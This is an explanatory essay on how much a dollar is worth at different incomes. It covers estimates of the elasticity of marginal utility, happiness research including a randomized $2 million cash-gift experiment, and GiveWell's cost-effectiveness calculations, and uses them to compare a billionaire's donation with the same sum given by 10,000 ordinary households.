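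In 2023, economists pooled 1,711 American and British estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility from 158 studies and found a mean of 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. At that mean, a dollar would be worth about 729 times as much to a household on $1,000 as to one on $60,000, compared with 60 times at an elasticity of 1. Despite the narrow interval, the individual estimates vary widely. Among those based on spending over time, 26 per cent were above 5 and 14 per cent were negative. A negative elasticity would mean that a dollar is worth more to the rich than to the poor. Studies since the turn of the century had a mean of 1.1, against 1.9 for older ones, but this difference was not statistically significant once the economists allowed for other differences between the studies.

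Another pair of economists made four new estimates for the United Kingdom alone, using different methods, and combined them with an existing estimate from happiness surveys to reach a central value of 1.5. Their income-tax estimate, based on the earnings and tax rates of British taxpayers between 2000 and 2010, was 1.515. The confidence interval for the combined figure excluded 1, the value in the British government's official guidance at the time.

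These averages may be too high if researchers tend not to publish low estimates. The economists who calculated the 1.61 mean found that it would take about 100 missing studies to move it to the edge of its interval, which they thought implausible. But Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, found this kind of bias in 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies. In the standard model, risk aversion equals η. After they corrected for the bias, the mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

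A more basic problem with estimates from risk is that people may also dislike risk for reasons that have nothing to do with what a dollar is worth to them. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that how people treat risk depends on their attitude to risk itself as well as on marginal utility. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* similarly argues that people turn down bets of $10, $100 or $1,000 far more often than diminishing marginal utility could plausibly explain.

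If η were a single fact about people, different questions should produce about the same value. To test this, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, used a telephone survey of 278 Americans in 2005, 207 of whom answered again six months later. One set of questions asked whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like the respondent's than a larger sum would to a family with twice the income. Someone who thinks $4,000 would make the same difference to the richer family has an η of 2, because a dollar is then worth four times as much to the poorer family. The mean η was 2.99 on these questions, but 2.28 on questions that compared the respondent's family with one that had half the income. People seem to have favored whichever family was like their own.

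The other questions gave very different results. The mean was 6.6 when respondents chose between a secure job and one that might double their income or cut it, and 24.4 when the possible gains and losses were smaller. Questions about paying a bill now or later gave a median of only 0.6. The highest median, 13.2, came from questions asking parents about helping a grown child who had less money. If η were 13.2, a dollar would be worth about 3 × 10²³ times as much at $1,000 as at $60,000, so those answers must reflect something besides the value of money. Kimball and colleagues conclude that no single number can describe all these attitudes.

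A gift moves money from one person to another, so the most relevant survey questions are those that compare families. However, the answers reflect what people believe about other families' welfare, not the welfare itself. The calculation also excluded respondents who didn't agree that $1,000 is worth more to a poor family than to a rich one, which raised the average slightly. A range of 1 to 2 for the elasticity of marginal utility covers the pooled British and American figures, and log utility is at the cautious end of that range.

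### Happiness and the logarithm of income

Log utility has more direct support from people's reports of how they feel. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, collecting about 1.7 million answers. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, and the slope was almost identical below $80,000 (0.109) and above it (0.110).

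A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that equal percentage rises in income go with equal rises in happiness. Households on $20,000 and $60,000 differ in happiness by as much as households on $60,000 and $180,000, although the second income gap is three times as large in dollars. The happiness that goes with one extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to income, which is what η = 1 means. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, points out that on this pattern the same sum should add 100 times as much happiness for people on $40,000 as for people on $4 million. That comparison extrapolates well beyond the evidence, though, because only 1.2 per cent of Killingsworth's sample earned more than $500,000 and Killingsworth treated them as one group.

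Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They look at *Income and emotional well-being*, a later reanalysis by Killingsworth and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, which found that happiness stops rising at higher incomes only among the least happy 20 per cent of people. Capra and Kniesner infer that marginal utility is no lower at high incomes than at low ones, and that the data don't support giving extra weight to poor people's dollars. But the constant slope they rely on relates happiness to the logarithm of income. The value of an extra dollar is that slope divided by income, so it falls as income rises. Their conclusion therefore holds for equal percentage changes in income, such as a 10 per cent pay rise, but not for equal dollar amounts, such as a gift of $1,000.

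They also point out that among the happiest people, happiness rises faster than the logarithm of income. Even for them, an extra dollar would add as much happiness at higher incomes only if the slope of happiness against log income grew in proportion to income. The flattening among the least happy is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, reanalyzed Killingsworth's published data without assuming a threshold and found only weak evidence of any flattening. The data included very few observations above $200,000.

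In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared the American sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, and found that the wealthy were considerably happier than high earners. If happiness keeps rising with wealth, the large donor loses something by giving, even if only a little.

Killingsworth's main sample contains nobody with a household income under $10,000, so it can't show what $1,000 does for a family that lives on $1,000 a year. The Gallup World Poll covers poor countries as well as rich ones, and the slope of life satisfaction against the logarithm of income is much the same in both. The slope does vary with inequality, however. In *Inequality and Social Rank*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that a 10 per cent rise in income adds more than twice as much life satisfaction in countries with low inequality as in countries with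 high inequality. They think this is because people care about their rank, and a given raise moves someone past more neighbors where incomes are close together. If that is right, some of what the recipients gain may be a loss to neighbors who received nothing.

These are also mostly correlations, and happier people may earn more because they are happier. Lottery winners are a useful check because luck decides who wins. Researchers who followed Swedish lottery players for 22 years found that winning raised life satisfaction by about 0.38 points on a 0-to-10 scale for each unit of log income, with the winnings converted into yearly income. The comparable figure from ordinary American survey data is 0.31. So income probably does raise reported life satisfaction, though whether such scales measure welfare is a separate problem.

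### The example with log utility

Under log utility, the welfare someone gains or loses is the logarithm of the ratio between their income before and after. For the $10 million given by one donor or by 10,000 households:

- The large donor's fortune falls from $10 billion to $9.99 billion, a loss of ln(10 / 9.99), or 0.001 units.
- Each ordinary household's income falls from $60,000 to $59,000, a loss of 0.0168 units, and the 10,000 households together lose about 168.
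- Each poor household's income doubles, a gain of ln(2), or 0.693 units, and the 10,000 poor households together gain about 6,931.

If each unit corresponds to roughly 0.3 points of life satisfaction, a recipient gains about 0.2 points out of 10 for a year, and a donor household loses about 0.005.

The billionaire's gift has a net benefit of 6,931 units, about 2.5 per cent more than the 6,763 units from the ordinary households' gifts. The difference is small because the recipient of each $1,000 gains about 41 times what the household that sent it loses. The ordinary households could close the gap by choosing a charity that did 2.5 per cent more good with their money, and real charities differ by far more than that.

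The result depends on the recipients being very poor. If they instead live on $30,000 a year, like some families who use an American food bank, an extra $1,000 adds only ln(31 / 30), or 0.033 units, and 10,000 such gifts add about 328. The ordinary households still lose 168, which is 51 per cent of the gain, so the large donor's gift now does about twice as much net good. The recipients gain the same amount either way, but a household on $60,000 that helps a household on $30,000 is moving money between two families whose circumstances aren't so different.

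### Wealth or income

This calculation measured the large donor's gift against wealth but the households' gifts against a year's income, a simplification that makes the large donor's loss look smaller. If the $10 million comes out of the fortune's yearly income of $500 million instead, the loss is ln(500 / 490), or 0.020 units, twenty times the earlier figure.

The larger figure, 0.020, is still negligible beside 168. Even a donor who normally spent $10.06 million a year and paid for the gift by living on $60,000 would lose only about 5 units under log utility, or 3 per cent of what the 10,000 households lose together.

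The larger figure matters for credit because the argument from sacrifice works only if the large donor loses less welfare than one ordinary household does. The household loses 0.0168 units, so when both gifts come out of income and η = 1, the billionaire's sacrifice is about 20 per cent larger. That seems wrong, and it may be, because a billionaire doesn't spend $500 million a year. If the gift comes out of money the donor would have saved, the donor's life doesn't change, and income is a poor guide to the loss.

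Raising η slightly is a less drastic way to rescue the argument. The two sacrifices are equal when η is about 1.02. At 1.61 the donor's loss is roughly 1/205 of the household's, and at 2 it is less than 1/6,900. So the claim that ordinary donors sacrifice more depends either on η being above 1, as most of the pooled estimates suggest, or on the billionaire spending far less than a full year's income.

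How we measure the households' loss matters more. If each household spreads the cost over 40 years by spending $25 less each year, the 10,000 households lose 167 units instead of 168. Measuring their loss against wealth, as we do for the donor, changes the total much more. They would lose 50 units if each had $200,000, but 513 units, about 7 per cent of what the poor recipients gain, if each had $20,000. Many households have no net wealth, and for them the logarithm is undefined. Income is the better measure for people who live on their earnings, but a household with no savings surely feels the loss of $1,000 more than its income alone suggests.

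### Faster-falling marginal utility

The table shows how the comparison changes as η rises, using the ends and mean of the 2023 confidence interval, the British estimate and log utility. The last two columns give the ordinary households' loss as a share of the recipients' gain.

| η | Value of a dollar at $1,000 compared with $60,000 | Loss as a share of the gain, recipients on $1,000 | Loss as a share of the gain, recipients on $30,000 |
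|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 times | 2.4% | 51% |
| 1.18 | 125 times | 1.2% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 465 times | 0.37% | 37% |
| 1.61 | 729 times | 0.25% | 34% |
| 2.05 | 4,418 times | 0.05% | 25% |

A higher η narrows the billionaire's advantage in the good the two gifts do. It mainly shrinks the household's loss relative to the recipient's gain, since the billionaire's dollars were already almost worthless to their owner. At the same time, the household's sacrifice grows relative to the billionaire's. Someone who believes marginal utility falls fast therefore has more reason to give ordinary donors extra credit, and less reason to care who pays when comparing the good the gifts do.

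The figures for recipients on $1,000 extrapolate well beyond the evidence. The pooled estimates come from the United States and Britain, where hardly anyone lives on so little, and the economists who produced them distrusted extreme weights enough to limit them to between 0.5 and 5 in their own applied work. If the recipients' weight were capped at 5 relative to a household on $60,000, the households' loss would be about 20 per cent of the recipients' gain. The economists adopted the cap to avoid controversy, though, and it is hard to see a moral reason for it.

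### When the same percentage is the same sacrifice

The experiments on penalties for small gifts found that people who see givers' incomes tend to judge them by the percentage they give. A tithe, the old religious rule of giving a tenth of one's income, also sets giving as a percentage. Equal percentages are equal sacrifices only if η = 1.

Suppose everyone gives the same share s of their income, so that someone with income y keeps (1 − s)y. If η = 1, the giver loses

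ln(y) − ln((1 − s)y) = −ln(1 − s)

Income has dropped out, so rich and poor lose the same amount. If η is anything else, the giver loses

y^(1 − η) × [1 − (1 − s)^(1 − η)] / (1 − η)

Everything after the multiplication sign is positive and the same for everyone, but y^(1 − η) falls as income rises if η is above 1 and grows if η is below 1. So giving the same percentage of income reduces a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's when η is above 1, and less when η is below 1.

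The tax formula gives the same answer. A flat tax has equal marginal and average rates, so it imposes equal sacrifice only when η = 1.

The difference is large for plausible values of η. If two households with incomes of $60,000 and $600,000 each give 10 per cent, and η is 1.61, the poorer one loses about four times as much welfare. The richer one would have to give about 32 per cent to lose as much. A billionaire with an income of $500 million would have to give about $437 million, or 87 per cent, to lose as much as the $60,000 household does by giving $1,000. Percentages are a better guide to sacrifice than dollars, but they overstate rich donors' sacrifice unless η is 1 or less.

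### Extra concern for the worse off

The analysis so far counts a unit of welfare as equally important whoever gets it. The utility weights on dollars only convert money into welfare. Some people also think that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. One could accept either the utility weights or prioritarianism without the other.

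A British survey in *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asked about levels of welfare rather than money. The median respondent gave an improvement at level 2 twice the weight of the same improvement at level 8. Diminishing marginal utility can't explain this preference, since the levels already measure welfare. Suppose one policy moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3, and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The second adds more welfare, but with weights of 100 and 50 the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000. Richer respondents gave slightly more priority to the worse off than poorer ones did.

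An η of 2 or 3, applied to dollars, may reflect only how fast money loses value as people get richer, or it may combine a slower decline with extra concern for the poor. Kimball and colleagues asked which sum "would make a bigger difference" because they wanted to measure only the value of money, but respondents who feel strongly about poverty may have let that concern affect their answers. Adding a further weight for the worse off to their estimate could then count the same concern twice and exaggerate the good a gift does. Some economists would have government analysts apply utility weights to correct the measurement, but leave any extra concern for the poor to elected officials because it is a moral judgment.

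In the example, giving extra weight to the worse off narrows the gap between the two gifts. If the recipients were at welfare level 2 and the ordinary households at level 8, the households' loss under log utility would count for 1.2 per cent of the recipients' gain instead of 2.4 per cent. Recipients on $30,000 are probably much closer to the givers in welfare, so the extra weight would make less difference, and the households' loss would still cancel much of the gain.

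## What happened when two donors gave away $2 million

*Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) reports a real experiment, unlike the invented running example. A rich couple gave away $2 million in gifts of $10,000 to 200 people in seven countries, and the researchers estimated how much happiness the money produced.

The couple have stayed anonymous. Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED, writes in a book excerpt published as mindbodygreen's *The Infectious Generosity Phenomenon (And Why You Should Care)* (2024) that they made a windfall on an investment in 2019 and wanted to give much of it to strangers. They first planned to give 100 people a total of $1 million. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, explains in TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024) that she wanted half the recipients to announce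 the gift on social media and half to keep it quiet, and that two groups of 50 might be too small to show a difference reliably. She asked for $2 million, expecting a refusal, but the couple agreed.

### How the experiment worked

In December 2020 Anderson invited people on Twitter to apply for a "mystery experiment" that might be stressful or life-changing. The invitation didn't mention money, and a couple of thousand people applied. Susan Pinker, in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*, writes that the organisers screened out anyone whose life a sudden influx of cash might endanger, leaving 300 participants. They chose 200 at random to receive $10,000 each through PayPal. The other 100, the control group, got $25 for each survey they filled in. Recipients had to spend the money within three months and report what they bought, but could otherwise spend it as they liked.

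Everyone completed a survey at the start and again after one, two, three and six months. They rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and how often they had positive and negative feelings from 1 to 5, according to Bendix's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*. Dwyer and Dunn registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the method that gave the most striking result after seeing the data. Because chance decided who got the money, the experiment avoids the doubt about cause and effect in Killingsworth's survey.

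The money made recipients happier than the control group, and three months after the spending deadline they were still happier than when they started. Recipients in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya gained three times as much happiness as those in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Dunn says the gift roughly doubled the first group's income for the year. People who earned $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people who earned $100,000, and Dwyer and Dunn could detect a benefit at household incomes up to $123,000.

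$123,000 is more likely the income at which 300 people were too few to tell a real gain from chance than the income at which money stops helping. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, point out that the gain shrinks in a straight line as the logarithm of income rises. If the gain at $100,000 is half the gain at $10,000, it doesn't reach zero until $1 million, and the expected gain at $123,000 is still about nine-tenths of the gain at $100,000.

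The gain also falls more slowly with income than log utility implies. A gift of $10,000 doubles an income of $10,000 but raises an income of $100,000 by only a tenth. Under log utility, the poorer person would therefore gain about seven times as much as the richer person, but in the experiment they gained twice as much. Perhaps part of the pleasure had little to do with what the money could buy. Several recipients told Anderson that the gift made them feel "seen", which could happen at any income.

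### Where "225 times" comes from

Dunn says the gifts produced 225 times as much happiness as the couple could have found for themselves with the same money. The estimate compares the total gain of the 200 recipients with the loss to the two donors. Dwyer and Dunn measured the recipients' gain against the control group. They inferred the couple's loss from earlier research on millionaires instead of measuring it.

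That research was *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which drew on two surveys of more than 4,000 millionaires in 17 countries. In the first survey, average life satisfaction across the wealth groups ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 on a 7-point scale. People worth $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million, and those worth more than $8 million were only slightly more satisfied. If millions of dollars make so little difference among millionaires, giving away $2 million should reduce a rich couple's happiness very little.

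Much of the 225 comes from the number of recipients. If the calculation counts both members of the couple, there were 100 recipients for each donor, and dividing 225 by 100 gives 2.25. So the average recipient gained a little over twice as much from $10,000 as each donor would have lost from giving up the $2 million. Splitting the money was so effective because 200 people received a gain of that size.

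The denominator, the couple's loss, is the weak part of the estimate. Donnelly and colleagues compared different millionaires at one time, and nobody in their surveys had just lost $2 million. The loss also depends on how rich the couple are. Under log utility, a couple worth $10 million would lose about five times as much welfare by giving away $2 million as a couple worth $50 million would. Killingsworth's comparisons also suggest that life satisfaction rises more steeply with wealth overall. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the wealthiest people scored close to 6 out of 7 for life satisfaction and people on low incomes just above 4, and the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle earners and the poor. If wealth matters that much among millionaires too, the couple lost more than Dwyer and Dunn assumed and 225 is too high.

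The comparison also depends on how long the recipients' gain lasted, which nobody knows. Dwyer told Bendix that some of the happiness may have been initial excitement and would probably fade. Suppose the gain disappeared right after the six-month survey, while the couple went on feeling slightly poorer for 30 years. The couple's loss would then last 60 times as long as the gain, and if 225 compares the two sides at a single moment, the ratio over time would be just under 4. That is too pessimistic, since the recipients were still happier at six months and some had paid down a mortgage or renovated a house.

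There are also errors in the other direction. Recipients spent more than $6,400 of the $10,000, on average, on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity, according to an abstract quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. The recipients' survey answers don't include those people's happiness. And if the couple enjoyed giving the money away, they may have lost no happiness, in which case the recipients' gain can't be divided by the couple's loss.

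### Who applied

Dwyer and Dunn acknowledge that the participants were all English-speaking Twitter users, and were fairly liberal and well educated. They had volunteered, without knowing what for, because the head of TED suggested it. Their incomes averaged about $54,000 and ranged from nothing to $400,000. Random assignment makes the comparison between recipients and controls fair, but it doesn't show whether a Kenyan farmer who has never heard of TED would gain as much as a Kenyan graduate who follows it.

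Other trials of cash gifts have had mixed results. Ania Jaroszewicz, a behavioral scientist at Harvard, oversaw one in which 5,000 low-income Americans received either $500 or $2,000, and neither group reported feeling better over the next 15 weeks. *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, the paper on that trial, suggests that receiving some money, but too little, made people more conscious of needs they still couldn't meet. If so, small gifts might do less good per dollar than large ones, at least for people who face higher costs and unpaid bills.

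The result most relevant to the running example comes from Malawi. In *Paying for Happiness*, Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018) followed 3,365 extremely poor households in a trial where the government gave regular cash to households in a randomly chosen half of the village clusters. After 17 months, caregivers in households that received the money were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to expect a better future. Nobody in the trial had applied through social media, and the recipients were much closer to the example's households on $1,000 a year than most of TED's volunteers were. So the claim that cash makes very poor people happier doesn't depend on the TED sample, though the size of the gain might.

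### Whether every point on the scale is the same size

Kaiser and Oswald raise a more general objection. A survey of income and happiness combines two relationships: how money affects a person's welfare, and how the person turns that welfare into a number. They call the second the reporting function, and nobody knows its shape. The two relationships multiply together:

reported gain = welfare gained × points of scale per unit of welfare

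Suppose $10,000 raises welfare by the same amount for a Kenyan who rates themselves 4 out of 7 and a Canadian who rates themselves 6. People may be reluctant to rate themselves near the top, much as teachers in some countries almost never award full marks. If each unit of welfare raises the Canadian's answer only a third as much as the Kenyan's, the Kenyan will appear to gain three times as much. The threefold difference between poorer and richer countries could in principle come entirely from how people answer the survey.

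The threefold figure could also be an underestimate. Kaiser and Oswald suggest that people may be able to suffer more than they can rejoice, in which case the low numbers on the scale cover a wider range of feeling than the high ones. A rise from 2 to 3 would then be a bigger improvement than a rise from 5 to 6, and the poorer recipients would have gained more than three times as much. The figure depends on the points being equally spaced, an assumption that Dwyer and Dunn mention in passing but do not test.

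The same applies to "225 times". If a point near the top of the scale, where the millionaires are, stands for three times as much welfare as a point where the recipients are, the ratio falls to 75. For the couple's loss to equal the recipients' gain, a point near the top would have to stand for 225 times as much, and it is hard to believe that people use a 7-point scale so unevenly. The ratio falls to 1.25, roughly break-even, only if the threefold distortion is combined with the most pessimistic assumption about time, that the gain lasted six months and the loss 30 years.

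So we can have little confidence in the exact figure, but we can be fairly confident that the money made recipients happier. That conclusion requires only that happier people tend to give higher numbers, which Kaiser and Oswald grant. Their own instinct is that Dwyer and Dunn are right. The objection also applies to the straight-line relationship between happiness and the logarithm of income in Killingsworth's data, which was the most direct evidence for log utility. It doesn't affect estimates of η that come from spending or taxes, since those don't use happiness scales.

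### What giving does for the giver

The calculations for the running example treat a gift only as a loss to the person who gives it. If people enjoy giving, the loss is smaller than calculated, and there may be no loss at all.

The best-known evidence is an experiment Dunn published in 2008 with the psychologists Aknin and Norton. Research assistants handed out $5 or $20 to people on the University of British Columbia's campus and randomly assigned each person to spend it on themselves or on somebody else. That evening the researchers phoned to ask how people felt. Those who had spent the money on others were happier, and the amount made no difference.

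The 2008 experiment had only 46 participants in four groups. The result was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, repeated the experiment with 133 students at Berkeley, who each got $10. On the original measure, an average of 11 questions about mood, the students who spent the money on others were no happier than those who spent it on themselves. Kim and colleagues estimate that the 2008 experiment had less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size their data allow. But when asked simply how happy they felt immediately after spending the money, the students who spent it on others scored 4.36 out of 5, against 4.04 for the rest.

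The original researchers replied that 133 people were also too few, since such experiments may need more than 200 in each group. They had run larger replications of their own and registered the analysis in advance. In one, 730 students spent $2.50 on a bag of treats for themselves or for a sick child in hospital, and those who bought for a child were clearly happier (p < 0.001). Two others asked people to remember a time they had spent money on themselves or on someone else. One found no effect, and the other, with 5,199 people, found a small one. Together, the experiments suggest that spending on others does make people happier, but the effect is so small that the 2008 experiment could have detected it only by luck.

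Surveys show a bigger difference. In the Gallup World Poll, people who had donated to charity in the past month were more satisfied with their lives, in both rich and poor countries. Dunn says the difference was about as large as the one associated with doubling household income. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, found the same pattern among 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan. Nearly nine in ten of them lived from paycheck to paycheck, so the link isn't confined to people with money to spare. But the link was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.21).

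Dunn warns that the Gallup result is only a correlation. Cheerful people may be readier to give, and someone who has had a good year may have more to give and more to be happy about. Aknin et al. (2013) ran experiments to test causation. In Canada, Uganda and India, people who recalled spending money on others felt happier, and so did people in Canada and South Africa whom the researchers assigned to buy items for charity rather than for themselves. These experiments support some causal effect, though nobody has shown that it is nearly as large as the effect of doubling someone's income.

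### Could 10,000 people's pleasure pay for their gifts?

In the running example, giving up the money lowers each ordinary household's life satisfaction by about 0.005 points out of 10 for a year. The pleasure of giving would make up for that if it raised life satisfaction by a quarter of a point for one week. The difference that Kim and colleagues found on their simpler question would also be enough if it lasted a little over two days, though that extrapolates far from a rating of how students felt after spending $10.

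The Gallup comparison gives a similar answer. Under log utility, a household's loss from giving is 2.4 per cent of the gain from doubling its income, so the happiness from giving would offset the loss if just 2.4 per cent of the link between donating and happiness were causal. If 10 per cent were causal, the 10,000 households would gain 525 units overall instead of losing 168, and their gifts would do about 7.6 per cent more good than the large donor's. This would reverse the earlier result.

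The large donor enjoys giving too, but no one person can feel 10,000 times as much pleasure as an ordinary donor, which is what it would take to match 10,000 households. Dunn thinks bigger gifts bring somewhat more happiness but says the relationship is weak, and in a 2008 study people who gave away $20 were no happier than those who gave away $5. If pleasure comes mostly from the act of giving rather than the size of the gift, dividing $10 million among many givers creates more of it, just as dividing the couple's $2 million among many recipients did.

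The households might not become much happier by giving. In most of the experiments, researchers gave people money and told them to spend it on others, and giving away $10 from a researcher is different from giving up a holiday. Gallup asked only whether people had donated, so a household that already gives to its church may gain nothing from giving to a second cause. Dunn also says that giving brings the most happiness when people feel connected to those they help, can see the result, and have chosen freely. People who send money to a stranger in another country will feel little connection and see little of the result unless the charity works to provide both.

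If the households enjoy giving, they lose some of their claim to extra credit. A household that ends up happier than if it had kept the money has made no sacrifice, just as Brenda made none when she moved into her apartment building. Those who think credit depends on concern for others have less reason to reduce the credit, since people usually enjoy helping because they care.

### No ordinary donors

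Dwyer and Dunn showed that one rich couple can do a great deal of good by giving money away. Their experiment had no group of ordinary donors, so we can only estimate whether the couple's gift did more good than the same sum from thousands of households would have.

Suppose 2,000 households on $60,000 had each given $1,000 to raise the same $2 million. Under log utility, they would have lost about 33.6 units in total, whereas a couple worth $50 million would have lost about 0.04 by giving the whole sum. If every recipient had earned the group's average income of $54,000, the 200 gifts of $10,000 would have added 34.0 units, so the households' loss would have cancelled almost all of the gain. Using the average understates the gain, because some recipients were much poorer and gained more. Even so, the figure of 225 depends heavily on the donors being rich and does not measure the benefit of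 generosity in general.

The recipients also knew that their money came from a couple who had chosen to give it to strangers, which may have changed how they felt and what they did. Claire Maxwell, a Canadian recipient, told Anderson that the donors "took a tremendous financial risk" and that she wanted to make them proud. But Dwyer and Dunn assume in their calculation that the gift was almost no sacrifice for the couple. Maxwell seems to have credited the donors with a sacrifice like that of the widow in the Temple, which they may not have made.

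It is unclear whether she would have felt the same about $10,000 collected from ten households that each went without something. Those households would have given up more, but a recipient might find it harder to feel grateful to ten strangers than to one couple. Maxwell thought she would have spent the money differently if she had won it in a lottery, and Anderson later wished the experiment had included a group who were told their money came from a lottery. Dunn said she would love to run that version if someone donated another $2 million.

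## Good done per dollar

The couple behind the TED experiment gave cash to people who earned about $54,000 a year on average. If they had spent the same $2 million on mosquito nets for Nigerian children, they would have saved roughly 460 lives, based on estimates from GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The large donor and the 10,000 households also have to choose where to give their $10 million, and that choice may matter more than whose money it is.

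An evaluator such as GiveWell starts with a sum of money and works out what it buys, such as nets delivered to homes (the outputs). It then estimates what the nets change, such as how many deaths they prevent (the outcomes), and how much better off people are (their welfare). Every step involves some guesswork, so the evaluator finally adjusts the answer for doubts about the evidence and for the chance that someone else would have paid.

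### Units of benefit and value weights

Health economists measure lost health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death, or the equivalent lost to poor health. Each condition has a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). GiveWell uses 0.237 for clubfoot in both feet, so living with it untreated for fifty years amounts to about 12 DALYs, the same as dying 12 years early.

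For programmes that raise incomes, the usual unit is a doubling of one person's income or spending for one year. Under log utility, a doubling is worth the same to rich and poor. A wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Someone who goes from 6 to 7 for two years gains two WELLBYs. The British Treasury adopted the WELLBY for evaluating policies in 2021, according to *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*.

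Value weights are the numbers an evaluator uses to compare different kinds of benefit. GiveWell (2025) gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 2.3 to preventing a year lost to disability. Its weight for saving a life ranges from 12 to 134 depending on the person's age, including 84 for a newborn, 127 for a child between one and four, and 86 for a forty-year-old.

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* has rough figures for three things that $10,000 could buy. Multiplying these figures by the weights puts all three on one scale.

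| What $10,000 buys | Weight for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled consumption for 15 very poor people for a year | 1 | 15 |
| Corrected clubfoot for 8 children | 30 | 240 |
| Prevention of 2 child deaths from malaria | 127 | 254 |

The cash figure leaves out health benefits and any gains to neighbors, but even if these doubled the figure, cash would still be far behind. Cash would beat malaria prevention only if saving a child were worth less than eight doublings of one person's income for a year, which few people would accept. The order of malaria prevention and clubfoot is much less certain. In early 2019 GiveWell gave a child's death a weight of only 48, which would give malaria prevention a score of 96, well below clubfoot's present value.

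GiveWell's staff set those earlier weights by averaging their own moral views. *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes how the research firm IDinsight then surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents cared more about preventing deaths, compared with raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff did, and they consistently preferred to save children under five. GiveWell raised the weights to 100 for both children and adults, then adjusted them by age after asking about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages. So the trade-off between lives and income partly reflects poor people's views, but large donors influenced the differences by age. GiveWell calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't satisfied with it.

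### From $1 million to lives saved

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* sets out a detailed calculation for a $96 million grant it recommended in December 2024. The Against Malaria Foundation is a charity that buys nets treated with insecticide. GiveWell uses Nigeria as the example and follows an imaginary $1 million:

1. It costs $20.20 to reach one child under five, so $1 million reaches about 49,500 children.
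2. About 22 per cent of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500.
3. The nets protect each child for 1.2 years.
4. Without nets, malaria would kill 0.68 per cent of these children each year.
5. The nets prevent 55 per cent of those deaths.
6. Multiplying these figures gives about 170 deaths prevented, at about $5,875 each.
7. Each of these deaths has a weight of 116, so the total is about 19,700 units of value. This is six times what GiveWell credits to $1 million of cash transfers.
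8. Young children's lives are only half of the modeled benefit. The rest comes from saving older people (20 per cent) and from higher earnings when protected children grow up (30 per cent), so the ratio doubles to about 12.
9. GiveWell adds 53 per cent for other benefits and drawbacks, which brings the ratio to about 18.
10. It subtracts 4 per cent for doubts about the charity and another 15 per cent because other funders might have paid for some of the nets.

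That leaves the nets about 15 times as cost-effective as cash, at about $4,300 per life saved. This is less than $5,875, probably because it includes older people.

The evidence that nets work is good, but the weakest input to the estimate is the rate at which malaria kills Nigerian children. GiveWell thinks there is an even chance that the true rate lies between 0.34 and 1.02 per cent, and across that range the final estimate goes from 7 to 22 times cash. No other input matters as much.

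In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest grant in its history. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the money will pay for 92 million nets, and people will receive 46 million more than they otherwise would have, at about $6 per additional net. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Its best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its cash benchmark, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8. At the time, GiveWell funded programmes above 6 times the benchmark, so the low end of the range is below its threshold.

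The benchmark may be out of date. GiveDirectly (2024), the charity whose cash transfers serve as the benchmark, reports that GiveWell revised its estimate of cash transfers in 2024 without changing its recommendations. If the benchmark still reflects an older, less favorable estimate, nets are less than 16 times as good as giving people money today.

### The same charities measured by life satisfaction

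The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, judges charities by WELLBYs alone. One of its top recommendations is StrongMinds, which treats depression in Uganda, Zambia and elsewhere by training local people to lead group therapy. The institute's *Charity evaluations* estimates that treating one person costs $44.56 and produces 1.80 WELLBYs, including the benefit to the rest of the household, or about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. A $1,000 transfer from GiveDirectly costs $1,221 to deliver and produces 9.2 WELLBYs, or 7.55 per $1,000. By this measure, therapy does about 5.3 times as much good per dollar as cash.

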